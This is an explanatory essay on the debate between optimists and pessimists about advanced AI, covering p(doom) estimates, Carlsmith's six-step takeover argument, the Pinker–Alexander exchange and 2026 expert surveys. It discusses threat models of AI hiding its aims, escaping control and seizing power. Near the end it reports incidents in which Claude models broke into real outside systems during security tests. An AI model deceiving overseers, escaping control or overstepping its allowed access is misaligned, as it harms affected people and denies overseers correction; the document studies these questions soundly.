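# Optimism and Pessimism about Advanced AI: The Debate among Technologists and Its Effect on What Gets Built

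## Who the optimists and pessimists are, and what they disagree about

Optimists about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to leave people richer, healthier and with more choice over how they live. Pessimists think it could kill everyone or leave humans without control over their future, and that the chance of this is too large to ignore. Many on both sides build or study AI for a living. They also disagree about whether dwelling on disaster helps to prevent it or keeps people from solving immediate problems.

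"Advanced AI" means today's most capable systems and the more capable ones that developers expect to build next. The most extreme case is superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and a system that doesn't is misaligned. A misaligned chatbot is mostly a nuisance, but people might be unable to correct or switch off a misaligned superintelligence. The result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

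People half-jokingly call their estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe their p(doom). The measure is loose because different speakers have different events and deadlines in mind. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later headed research at the US AI Safety Institute, gave several figures in 2023, two of which could each be called his p(doom). He put about 50% on humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% on AI taking over.

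Techno-optimists expect technology, including advanced AI, to do far more good than harm, and they usually want it built quickly. AI-risk pessimists think a catastrophe from advanced AI is likely enough that it should determine what people do now. Their opponents call them "doomers", a word journalists have adopted.

### How the debate began

In the autumn of 1998 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him predict that people would turn into robots or fuse with them. The conversation bothered Joy for months. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms) could make humans an endangered species. He was frightened that robots and engineered germs, unlike bombs, might copy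 themselves. A small group with the right knowledge could release one without a large factory or rare materials. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day by 2030, which would make an intelligent robot possible. After a career spent trying to make software reliable, he doubted that these technologies would work as planned, and he proposed giving up some lines of research.

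Joy also reported two early estimates of humanity's odds of survival. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. The two estimates hardly conflict, since Kurzweil's allows a risk of almost 50%, which is well above Leslie's minimum. Joy found neither encouraging. He and Kurzweil differed less over the odds than over how they felt about going ahead at such odds.

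Over the following decade much of the discussion moved online. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, argued that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, and a community of readers discussed the question on the forum LessWrong. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined the term p(doom) in a 2009 comment there. The forum's worries soon reached people who would build AI systems. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, answered questions on LessWrong and put the risk at roughly 5% to 50%.

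Fears about AI also shaped the companies building it. According to eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the factions from the news agency AFP, OpenAI's backers founded it in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google with the technology. Dario Amodei later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic because he felt OpenAI was not taking the dangers seriously enough.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, an argument among specialists became public. In March 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark organised an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Elon Musk signed it, but Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of the biggest companies then selling AI, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had not.

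Two months later, on 30 May 2023, several leaders of AI companies did sign a warning. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, signed, as did the optimist Kurzweil. Such a broad group signed partly because the statement committed nobody to anything in particular, whereas a pause would have delayed the companies by six months.

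Critics, including Human Rights Watch staff, replied that scientists should focus on AI's known harms instead of speculative ones. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru objected to hearing about the danger from people who had invested billions of dollars in AI companies. Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, which hosts the statement, argued that societies can manage several risks at once and don't need to choose between them.

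Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was a powerful ally, and his firm, a16z, published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023.

### The camps in autumn 2026

Three years later, eNCA describes two hostile camps and a cautious middle. Most of the doomers now work at AI companies, universities, or both. Amodei is one of those at a company. Hinton, Bengio and Tegmark are also in this camp, as is Yudkowsky, who is further outside the industry.

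The doomers' opponents, the accelerationists, see technological progress as inevitable and good, and often profit from it. Andreessen is the best known, along with David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, and Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that AI runs on, also wants to go faster. AFP places Yann LeCun in this camp too. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and has spent years calling their warnings overblown. The investors in the camp oppose regulation and speak of a well-financed doomsday "cult". They accuse the doomers of acting on behalf of companies that want rules to crush smaller rivals. Andreessen and his allies fund political action committees, which back candidates in American elections, and Anthropic leads an effort to match their spending.

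Large firms hold the middle ground between the optimists and the pessimists. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have long talked about safety while keeping regulation to a minimum. AFP puts OpenAI in the same group, describing its leaders as talking about the dangers of AI while speeding up its development.

These camps show who is allied with whom better than they show what each person believes. The label "doomer" is applied both to Amodei, who has put the chance of things going very badly at up to 25%, and to Yudkowsky, whose figure is above 95%. Amodei runs a company that builds the most advanced systems, and his critics call this hypocritical. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that stopping such systems might require an airstrike on a rogue data centre. Other people don't fit any camp. For example, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives a p(doom) of 12% and promotes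 d/acc, a programme of speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack.

AFP's guide also leaves out people who worry mainly about what AI is already doing, though they have long been part of the debate. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) distinguishes people alarmed by present-day chatbots and deepfakes (convincing fabricated video) from those who fear the far future and those motivated by profit or national security. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, by a self-described skeptic, lists many current harms, including disinformation, nonconsensual sexual images, invented court cases and faulty facial recognition.

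With that group included, the debate has at least three sides, and the alliances shift from issue to issue. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* calls the present-harms group "realists" and the accelerationists "boosters", and works through the pairs:

- Realists and doomers agree that AI poses serious risks and that boosters do damage by playing them down.
- Realists and boosters agree that extinction should not be a big worry now, and that doomers do damage by talking about it.
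- Doomers and boosters agree that AI is advancing extremely fast and that something like artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human abilities across the board, could arrive within a few years. Both fault the realists for refusing to see it.

Doomers and boosters share some assumptions that have also drawn criticism. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to keep humanity safe from it. Rapid progress has made claims about how fast AI will develop harder to dispute, but it does not show that the technology is unstoppable or that its makers are the right people to be in charge of it.

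### Two questions inside one word

Someone who claims to be "optimistic about AI" may mean that a good outcome is likely, or that people can bring one about if they try. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating these two beliefs as one.

The economics blogger Noah Smith distinguished several such meanings in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, which he wrote in October 2023 because he liked Andreessen's manifesto but did not think it quite expressed his view. He defined positive techno-optimism as the belief that plenty of useful technology remains to be discovered, and normative techno-optimism as the belief that new technology will make the world better. He used "positive" as economists do, to describe claims about what is the case rather than what is good. His example was autonomous drones, which he was sure would improve enormously over the next decade. He expected armies to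 be their main users and was not very confident that they would improve human welfare.

Under this distinction, the typical AI-risk pessimist is, despite the name, a strong positive techno-optimist, because anyone who fears a superintelligence must believe that engineers can build one. Boosters share that belief and also hold the normative one, while many realists doubt both.

Smith then divides each kind of optimism into passive and active. A passive optimist thinks technology will keep advancing, or keep improving life, no matter what anyone does. An active optimist thinks this will happen only if people take the right steps. Smith considers himself more active than passive. He fears, for instance, that political division will leave research underfunded, and he points out that it took many years of labour, consumer and environmental law to make industrial technology tolerable. On the day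 the post appeared, LeCun wrote that he too subscribed to the active form, in both its positive and normative versions.

Smith expects technology to do good because it gives humanity more options to choose from collectively, and he thinks people should have as much choice as possible. He admits that he cannot prove this, calling it a moral intuition, and concedes that China's digital surveillance seriously challenges it. He also thinks that scientists who refuse to build a technology, including nuclear weapons and AI, are in effect saying that society cannot choose well. A key disagreement between him and the pessimists is whether his argument applies to superintelligence. A person can accept all of it for vaccines and printing presses and still reject it for superintelligence, because a misaligned system would make the choices itself and society would lose the power to decide.

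Smith's term "active optimism" is useful in the AI debate if widened slightly to mean the belief that effort can bring about a good outcome, whatever the present odds. Forecast optimism and forecast pessimism are beliefs about how probable good or bad outcomes are, so a forecast pessimist can also be an active optimist, and many are. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported the view of Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity. Soares was campaigning on the basis that there was still time to stop it.

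Both optimism and pessimism can also lead people to do little, from complacency when a good outcome seems assured or from fatalism when a bad one does.

| Expected outcome | Can effort change it? | Who has held this view | What they thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | Noah Smith, 2023 | Technology usually improves life, but the right policies matter a great deal (Smith) |
| Good | Little need for it | Bill Joy in the 1980s, on nanotechnology | Abundance was coming in due time, so present problems felt less pressing (Joy) |
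| Bad | Yes | Nate Soares, 2025 | Superhuman AI threatens everyone, and people must stop it soon (New Hampshire Public Radio) |
| Bad | Not in the end | Hans Moravec, late 1990s | Robots will eventually succeed humans, though governments can delay it (Joy) |

Joy himself moved between these positions. In the mid-1980s he read *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler's book on nanotechnology, and felt calmer, because if incredible progress was perhaps inevitable, it made no sense to stay up all night working. When he reread the book more than ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. By 2000 his view was close to the one Soares holds now. His friend Danny Hillis, who had helped found a supercomputer company, stayed calm. When the subject of humans merging with robots came up over dinner, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people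 would get used to them.

Moravec, a leading robotics researcher, only partly fits the last row. Joy describes him as believing that humans clearly face extinction, but also quotes him saying that governments could use taxes to support people in style on what robots produce, "perhaps for a long while". Complete fatalists are hard to find in print, but this is weak evidence that they are rare, because someone who thinks nothing can be done has little reason to write about it.

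A p(doom) cannot reveal which column someone belongs in, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *e* be the chance that people make a serious effort at safety, *a* the chance of catastrophe if they do, and *b* the chance of catastrophe if they do not. Then:

p(doom) = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*

Suppose one person thinks the risk is 10% with or without an effort to reduce it. Another thinks it is 1% with the effort and 46% without, and gives an 80% chance that the effort happens. The second person's total is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 46%, or 10%, so both would give the same p(doom). But the first thinks the effort would make no difference, while the second thinks it would lower the risk by 45 percentage points. They disagree about tractability, which is how much a unit of effort improves the chance of success.

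### The case against the labels

Some participants in the debate would drop the terms "optimist" and "pessimist" altogether. One of them uses himself as an example. He is hopeful that governments can agree on a treaty to prevent superintelligence, so he could fairly call himself an AI optimist. Yet he might agree entirely with a "doomer" about what superintelligence would do if someone built it. Neither term describes both his hope for a treaty and his dread of superintelligence.

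The labels can also hide a difference in values. Some people share the pessimists' forecast that AI will replace humanity but count as optimists because they think that would be good. Bengio has written that the computer scientist Rich Sutton seems to want humans to welcome their "future overlords". Bengio considers this attitude dangerous because it could cause otherwise effective safety measures to fail.

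Critics of the labels have proposed substitutes. "AI risk skeptic" is the most exact, since it names the claim the person doubts. "AI prepper" and "AI strategist", both proposed as replacements for "doomer", have not caught on, and "strategist" looks like an attempt to win the argument by renaming one side. Others see no problem with "optimist" and "pessimist" because, they say, everyone knows that optimists think AI will go well and pessimists think it will go badly. Those labels are adequate for forecasts, but they don't indicate whether someone wants a pause in development, stricter laws, or AI models that anyone may download and alter.

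The labels "optimist" and "pessimist" can hide agreement, as a Facebook exchange between LeCun and Bengio shows. LeCun called on a silent majority of AI scientists to speak up. He meant those who don't believe in extinction scenarios or who think people have the agency to make AI safe, and who see open-source AI as the best way to do it. Bengio, whom the press cast as the pessimist to LeCun's optimist, agreed with him about agency. "Indeed we do have agency", he wrote, and complained that the world was investing 50 to 100 times more in making AI capable than in making it safe. They disagreed about how to use that agency. LeCun wanted powerful models open to all, which Bengio compared to giving everyone a machine gun.

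## How people arrive at a high or a low probability of catastrophe

Most people who give a p(doom), or probability of catastrophe from AI, don't explain how they arrived at it. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, did so in his 2021 paper *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which split the question into six steps and put a probability on each. Two people who assign their own probabilities to these steps can see which ones they disagree on, even if their totals are far apart.

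### Six steps and their product

Carlsmith considers AI that outperforms the best humans at work that brings power, such as science or political strategy. This AI also makes and follows plans, and it can predict how gaining power would help them. Each probability in his chain is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
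| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that look good enough to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
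| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's total was about 5%, which he had raised to more than 10% by the following year. Reviewers who assigned their own probabilities to the same steps got totals from far below 1% to above 75%.

Moderate disagreements at each step are enough to produce a gap like that. Someone who gives each of the six steps a probability of 90% gets a total of 0.9⁶, or 53%, while someone who gives each step 50% gets 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. The first total is 34 times the second, although the two people's estimates for each step differ by a factor of only 1.8. Resolving the disagreement about one step therefore closes little of the gap. If the second person raises their estimate for a single step to 90%, their total rises only from 1.6% to 2.8%.

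### Why the product can mislead

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. At even odds for each stage, Trump's chance came to about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky has used the case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

Silver multiplied correctly, but his later probabilities were too low. A candidate who has survived four stages is much stronger than the one Silver was judging in August, so the chance of surviving the fifth should be better than even. Similarly, an AI system that has deceived its developers and escaped their control must be very capable, so the chance that anyone stops it should be lower than it looked at the start.

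Suppose catastrophe requires six steps, and someone thinks two views of the world are equally likely. Each step has a 90% chance in the first view and a 50% chance in the second. The chance of catastrophe is then 53% in the first view and 1.6% in the second, which averages to 27%. If the person instead gives each step the average chance, 70%, and multiplies, the answer is 12%. This is too low because each step that happens is evidence for the first view, so the later steps should get more than 70%.

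The result also depends on how many steps the forecaster chooses. Someone who says "80%" whenever a step seems likely will get 26% from a chain of six steps and 7% from a chain of twelve, even if both chains describe the same scenario. Carlsmith's chain covers only one route to disaster and leaves out others, such as people deliberately using AI to make a plague. Even if all six of his numbers were right, their product would be too low as an overall p(doom).

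Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is still useful because it requires people to say what they think has to happen for a catastrophe to occur, which a p(doom) alone doesn't. But a low product is weak evidence of safety unless the person estimating it has thought hard about how the steps depend on each other.

### Which side has to meet the conditions

In November 2026 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker turned the same arithmetic on Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker thinks six things would all have to happen first, which appear in 网易's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation of his essay:

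1. AI becomes intelligent enough to invent weapons such as deadly nanobacteria that spread on the jet stream.
2. It adopts the aim of killing every man, woman and child.
3. It hides this aim from the engineers who build and test it, and escapes their control.
4. It acquires the physical means to kill more than eight billion people, including those on islands and in submarines.
5. It overcomes governments, armies, health services, other AI systems and everyone who wants to stay alive.
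6. It carries out the entire plan flawlessly in an unpredictable world.

If the six probabilities are equal, each must be about 82% for their product to reach 30%. Pinker gives this as the reason for his doubt.

His argument works well against any single detailed story. Details make a story more vivid but less likely, and the literature of AI doom is full of them. As an estimate of the risk, though, his argument has the same weakness as Silver's. An AI that could do the first thing on the list would probably also be good at the third, fourth and fifth, so 82% for those is less implausible than it sounds. Some of the conditions are also stricter than they need to be. Airborne nanobacteria are unnecessary if ordinary biological weapons would work, and a plan that left a few thousand powerless survivors would still be an existential catastrophe. The second condition is harder to dismiss, because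 capability alone doesn't give a system a reason to kill anyone.

Multiplying probabilities can also produce a high estimate of catastrophe. A safe outcome might require that developers find an alignment method that works, that it keeps working as systems improve, that every leading company uses it, that tests catch the remaining failures, that nobody steals a dangerous model and strips out its safeguards, and that governments act on warnings. If each of these six things has a 90% chance of going right, the chance that all of them do is 53%, which leaves a 47% chance of disaster.

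Much of the dispute is about whether catastrophe or survival requires a long list of conditions to be met. Pinker starts from a world that carries on and lists what would have to happen to end it, while pessimists start from a world with superintelligence and list what would have to go right for humanity to survive. The pessimists' list has flaws similar to those in Pinker's, because failing one of its six conditions might be harmless, and a society that meets five will probably meet the sixth.

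### The case that disaster is the default

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the burden of proof should fall on those who say AI is safe. They begin by noting that engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern system's outputs score well, rather than writing in its goals, and that any drives that form along the way are a by-product. They compare this to evolution, which shaped humans to like energy-rich food. Humans went on to invent sweeteners with no energy in them, which nobody would have guessed from early humans' taste for ripe fruit.

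Some people arrive at a high probability of catastrophe because they expect a superintelligence's aims to be far from what its makers intended. Whatever those aims were, they argue, it would have a use for matter and energy, and keeping humans alive and happy is almost never the most efficient way to get anything done. They think people would die because it used the planet for other purposes, even if it didn't hate anyone.

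In *Are you just pessimistic?*, an online companion to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge that they are simply gloomy people. They consider themselves more enthusiastic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and somewhat less worried about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They think humanity's future will probably be wonderful if it avoids wiping itself out. They single out smarter-than-human AI because other technologies don't think for themselves or make plans to escape.

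This is a fair answer to a charge about temperament. By the usual definition, the two of them are techno-optimists who make one exception. That doesn't show the exception is correct, and they say so, since they want readers to judge the arguments and ignore anyone's disposition.

Yudkowsky and Soares also respond to readers who hear both hopeful and frightening stories and settle on a medium probability. They imagine someone who predicts that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. An inventive writer could fill a book with stories of how that came about, but the prediction would still be absurd, because an outcome that specific won't happen unless something powerful is steering towards it. They think a future that is good for humans is specific in the same way. They add that even someone who stops at fifty-fifty has more than enough reason to support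 aggressive international action, so their case for a treaty doesn't depend on their own far higher estimate.

A major point of disagreement is whether good futures are extremely rare among possible ones. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the pessimist argument step by step before arguing against it. One step is that a goal-directed superhuman system would aim for an outcome about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. One reply in the essay is that a rare outcome can still be easy to produce if training aims at it. A program that coloured pixels at random would almost never draw a human face, but image generators routinely draw convincing ones because developers trained them on faces.

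Pessimists reply that an ordinary sample from what a system has learned can look fine even when the extreme is grotesque, and that a superintelligence might push for extremes. For example, when a computer searches for the picture that a face-recognition program scores highest, the result can be a pattern no person would see as a face. Nobody knows yet whether a superintelligence would behave more like an image generator, which produces ordinary samples, or more like this search, and we can't tell which from the rarity of good futures.

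Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text for critics to refute. The three work at Mechanize, an AI company, and people often tell them that their work will destroy the world. They make a more serious charge in their title, that nobody could prove the stories wrong. If a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, then good behaviour today is as consistent with danger as with safety. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated people who insist that only empirical evidence counts.

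The charge is partly right, because good behaviour by weak systems does little to refute Yudkowsky and Soares. But their theory has consequences that researchers can look for before it is too late, such as systems that act differently when they think nobody is watching, or hidden aims that show up in a network's inner workings.

### Why some people expect control to be easy

Machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute the third step in Carlsmith's argument, the claim that alignment is hard. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

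Belrose and Pope compare training an AI with raising a child or a dog. A parent can't see into a child's brain or edit it and can only use words, rewards and example, yet this usually works. AI developers can read every number in their system and change any of them. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent works out how much each number contributed to an error and adjusts them all to reduce it. They argue that secret plotting would take up some of the network's capacity without improving its score, so training would tend to remove it. Developers can also copy a system, test it in thousands of invented situations and go back to an earlier version, none of which a parent can do with a child.

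They also think human values are easy to learn. Moral judgements appear throughout the text that language models train on, and the basic ones are simple. A model should therefore learn them well before it is capable enough to scheme.

The weak point in Belrose and Pope's argument is that people can read the numbers inside a network without knowing what they do. Gradient descent corrects only errors that affect the score, and an honest system and a scheming one would score the same if they gave the same answers throughout training. Belrose and Pope then have to assume that scheming takes more computation than honesty, which is plausible, but nobody has established it for systems much smarter than people. Still, they identify a real flaw in the comparison with evolution, which has no mechanism for inspecting a brain or reversing a mistake.

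Other optimists expect real alignment problems but think people will fix them in time. In a 2019 interview, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave a 90% chance that AI would be safe without extra intervention from people worried about long-term risks. He expected AI to develop fairly gradually and thought its developers would correct safety problems as they came up. He also assumed that many people would work on the fixes.

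His view depends on serious failures appearing first in mild forms. Many do. Models that make things up or flatter their users annoy millions of people, which gives developers a strong reason to fix them. Pessimists worry about a failure that stays hidden until the system is powerful enough to get away with it, when developers might not get a second chance. Gradual progress helps less with hidden failures. It also helps less with failures of any kind if each new generation of AI arrives before developers have understood the last.

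### Why some people expect institutions to set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put less weight on what happens inside the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy slowly. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually too, because people need time to adapt, and more slowly still in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can be fatal.

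Slow adoption leaves time to notice problems and filters out unsuitable systems. An AI that followed orders with the foolish literalness of the machines in some doom stories would fail at booking a flight, so nobody would put it in charge of a power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor also trust precautions that engineers already use for unreliable software, such as narrow permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. These can contain even a misaligned system. In Carlsmith's terms, they lower the probabilities of the fourth and fifth steps but have less bearing on the third.

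They restated their position in November 2026, with Rishi Bommasani, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. AI had advanced a long way by then, and the three call it transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that changes in people and organisations will determine how fast it affects the world. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence.

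That last possibility is the most difficult for their view, because an AI company can set its newest model to work on the company's own research the day training finishes, while a hospital may take ten years to change how it works. If AI research consists mostly of checkable tasks, a lab could get very far before the rest of society had adjusted to the previous model. If it depends heavily on judgement about open-ended questions, the chasm the three describe would slow the lab down too. Their view is also compatible with a lot of worry. They urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, which suggests they don't think a good outcome is assured.

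### Pinker and Alexander, autumn 2026

Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases, waits until people think they have solved alignment, and then exterminates them. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on 20 September 2026 because he was tired of hearing Pinker call such worries paranoid.

Six days later, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined Alexander's proposal for a formal debate because he considered such debates a spectator sport. He apologised for any offence but maintained that most doom scenarios were preposterous, including one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth.

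**What intelligence is.** Pinker accuses doomers of treating intelligence as a scale of power that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. He adds that it can know only what someone has found out by observation and experiment, no matter how hard it thinks.

Alexander replies that his argument needs only the everyday sense of "smarter". In that sense, he says, GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be smarter than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass humans. He also offers evidence that abilities rise together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found a similar pattern in rats and other animals. The same is true of AI models. The ones that translate best also write the best sonnets and make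 the best political forecasts, often without special training in either.

Later progress supports Alexander's view that "smarter" means something for AI. A single series of models has improved at a huge range of tasks, which would be strange if intelligence were only a collection of unrelated skills. But Pinker's point about the need for experiment still stands. Alexander mentions that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians can settle such questions by reasoning alone, whereas most of biology and the development of new weapons require experiments. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't show how far a superintelligence could get with little experimenting, which is one of the largest open questions behind any p(doom).

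**Whether progress stops.** In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022), a computer scientist, recalls an email discussion about whether bigger language models would eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were among those more struck by GPT-3's mistakes, while Alexander and Aaronson were more struck by its abilities.

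Early models couldn't, for example, reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI at the time couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would "improve exponentially".

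Pinker expected the models to stay roughly where they were, but they improved. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually and claims only that nobody has a good argument for where. This should worry anyone whose low p(doom) depends on AI stopping just short of human ability, though it doesn't show that AI will go far beyond that level.

Pinker could also make an argument that doesn't assume AI progress will stop. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania published an email discussion with him about diminishing returns to intelligence, the idea that each increase in intelligence helps less than the last. If outcomes depend mostly on luck, resources and other people's cooperation, a mind far more intelligent than any human might still have trouble taking over. Better models don't refute this argument, because it concerns how much a system can achieve with its intelligence.

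In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that people who predict an AI catastrophe confuse intelligence with motivation. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, while the desire for power is a separate trait that humans have because they evolved in competition with one another. In a November interview with Shermer (2026, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*), Pinker also discussed whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

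Pinker and the pessimists both accept that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, which the pessimists call the orthogonality thesis. Pinker concludes from it that a clever machine needn't be ambitious, while Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it needn't be kind. Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about their book of the same name, calls the thesis one of the crucial supports of their case.

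They then argue that money, computers and freedom from interference are useful for nearly any goal, so a system might seek power without caring about power at all. In *AI 2027* the AI kills people because they have become "too much of an impediment". This argument also answers a cruder version of Pinker's objection. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) interviewed Kaplan, an entrepreneur who earned one of the first doctorates in AI, in 1979. He called it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems would come alive, realise that people were exploiting them and rise up. Kaplan could be entirely right about that without refuting Yudkowsky and Soares, because their argument doesn't require the AI to resent anyone.

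Pinker also used to argue that a machine intelligent enough to conquer the world would not misunderstand a request for paperclips. Today's models usually understand what people mean, so he was right that machines taking instructions too literally were the wrong thing to fear. It is still unclear whether a system that understands what people want will also try to do it.

The best recent evidence on that comes from accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models dismissed signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. A pessimist can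 fairly point out that the models crossed a line because doing so helped with the task, which is the mechanism the theory describes. Pinker's supporters can point out that the models had no goal beyond the task. The cases make it more credible that an AI may cross lines as a means to its goal, but they don't support the idea that AI develops a wish to rule.

Pinker calls estimates like Alexander's "moods with decimal points". *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the novelist's voice, gives Pinker a point for the phrase and Alexander a point for defending calculation as such. That seems about right. Alexander's range of one in five to one in three is a judgement that no formula produces. Pinker's confidence that the risk is small is also a judgement, and stating it without a number doesn't make it better founded.

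Robbins also notices how little the two men disagree about policy. Both think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it, and neither wants a ban.

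## How far apart informed groups are, and why debate moves them little

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists well-known experts' estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, which range from 0% (LeCun) through about 50% (Hinton and Christiano) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). People who are famous for a strong opinion are a poor guide to what the rest of their field thinks, so several organisations have asked larger groups the same question.

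### What the 2026 panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 1%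 in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one, and the chance by 2100 at 2% and 10%.

Neither figure is quite a p(doom). Killing a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, would still fall far short of extinction. On the other hand, the question leaves out a future in which AI takes permanent control but kills hardly anyone.

The forecasters largely agreed that speed is dangerous because it gives governments and everyone else less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would get so large, since some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting first. The panel thinks such accidents are likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Members of the public gave 35%.

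The next round of questions, in June and July, was about benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Life expectancy in the United States would reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Rich economies, which have grown by about 2% a year for two decades, would be growing by 5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid. But forecasters expect life satisfaction to stay almost flat however fast AI progresses.

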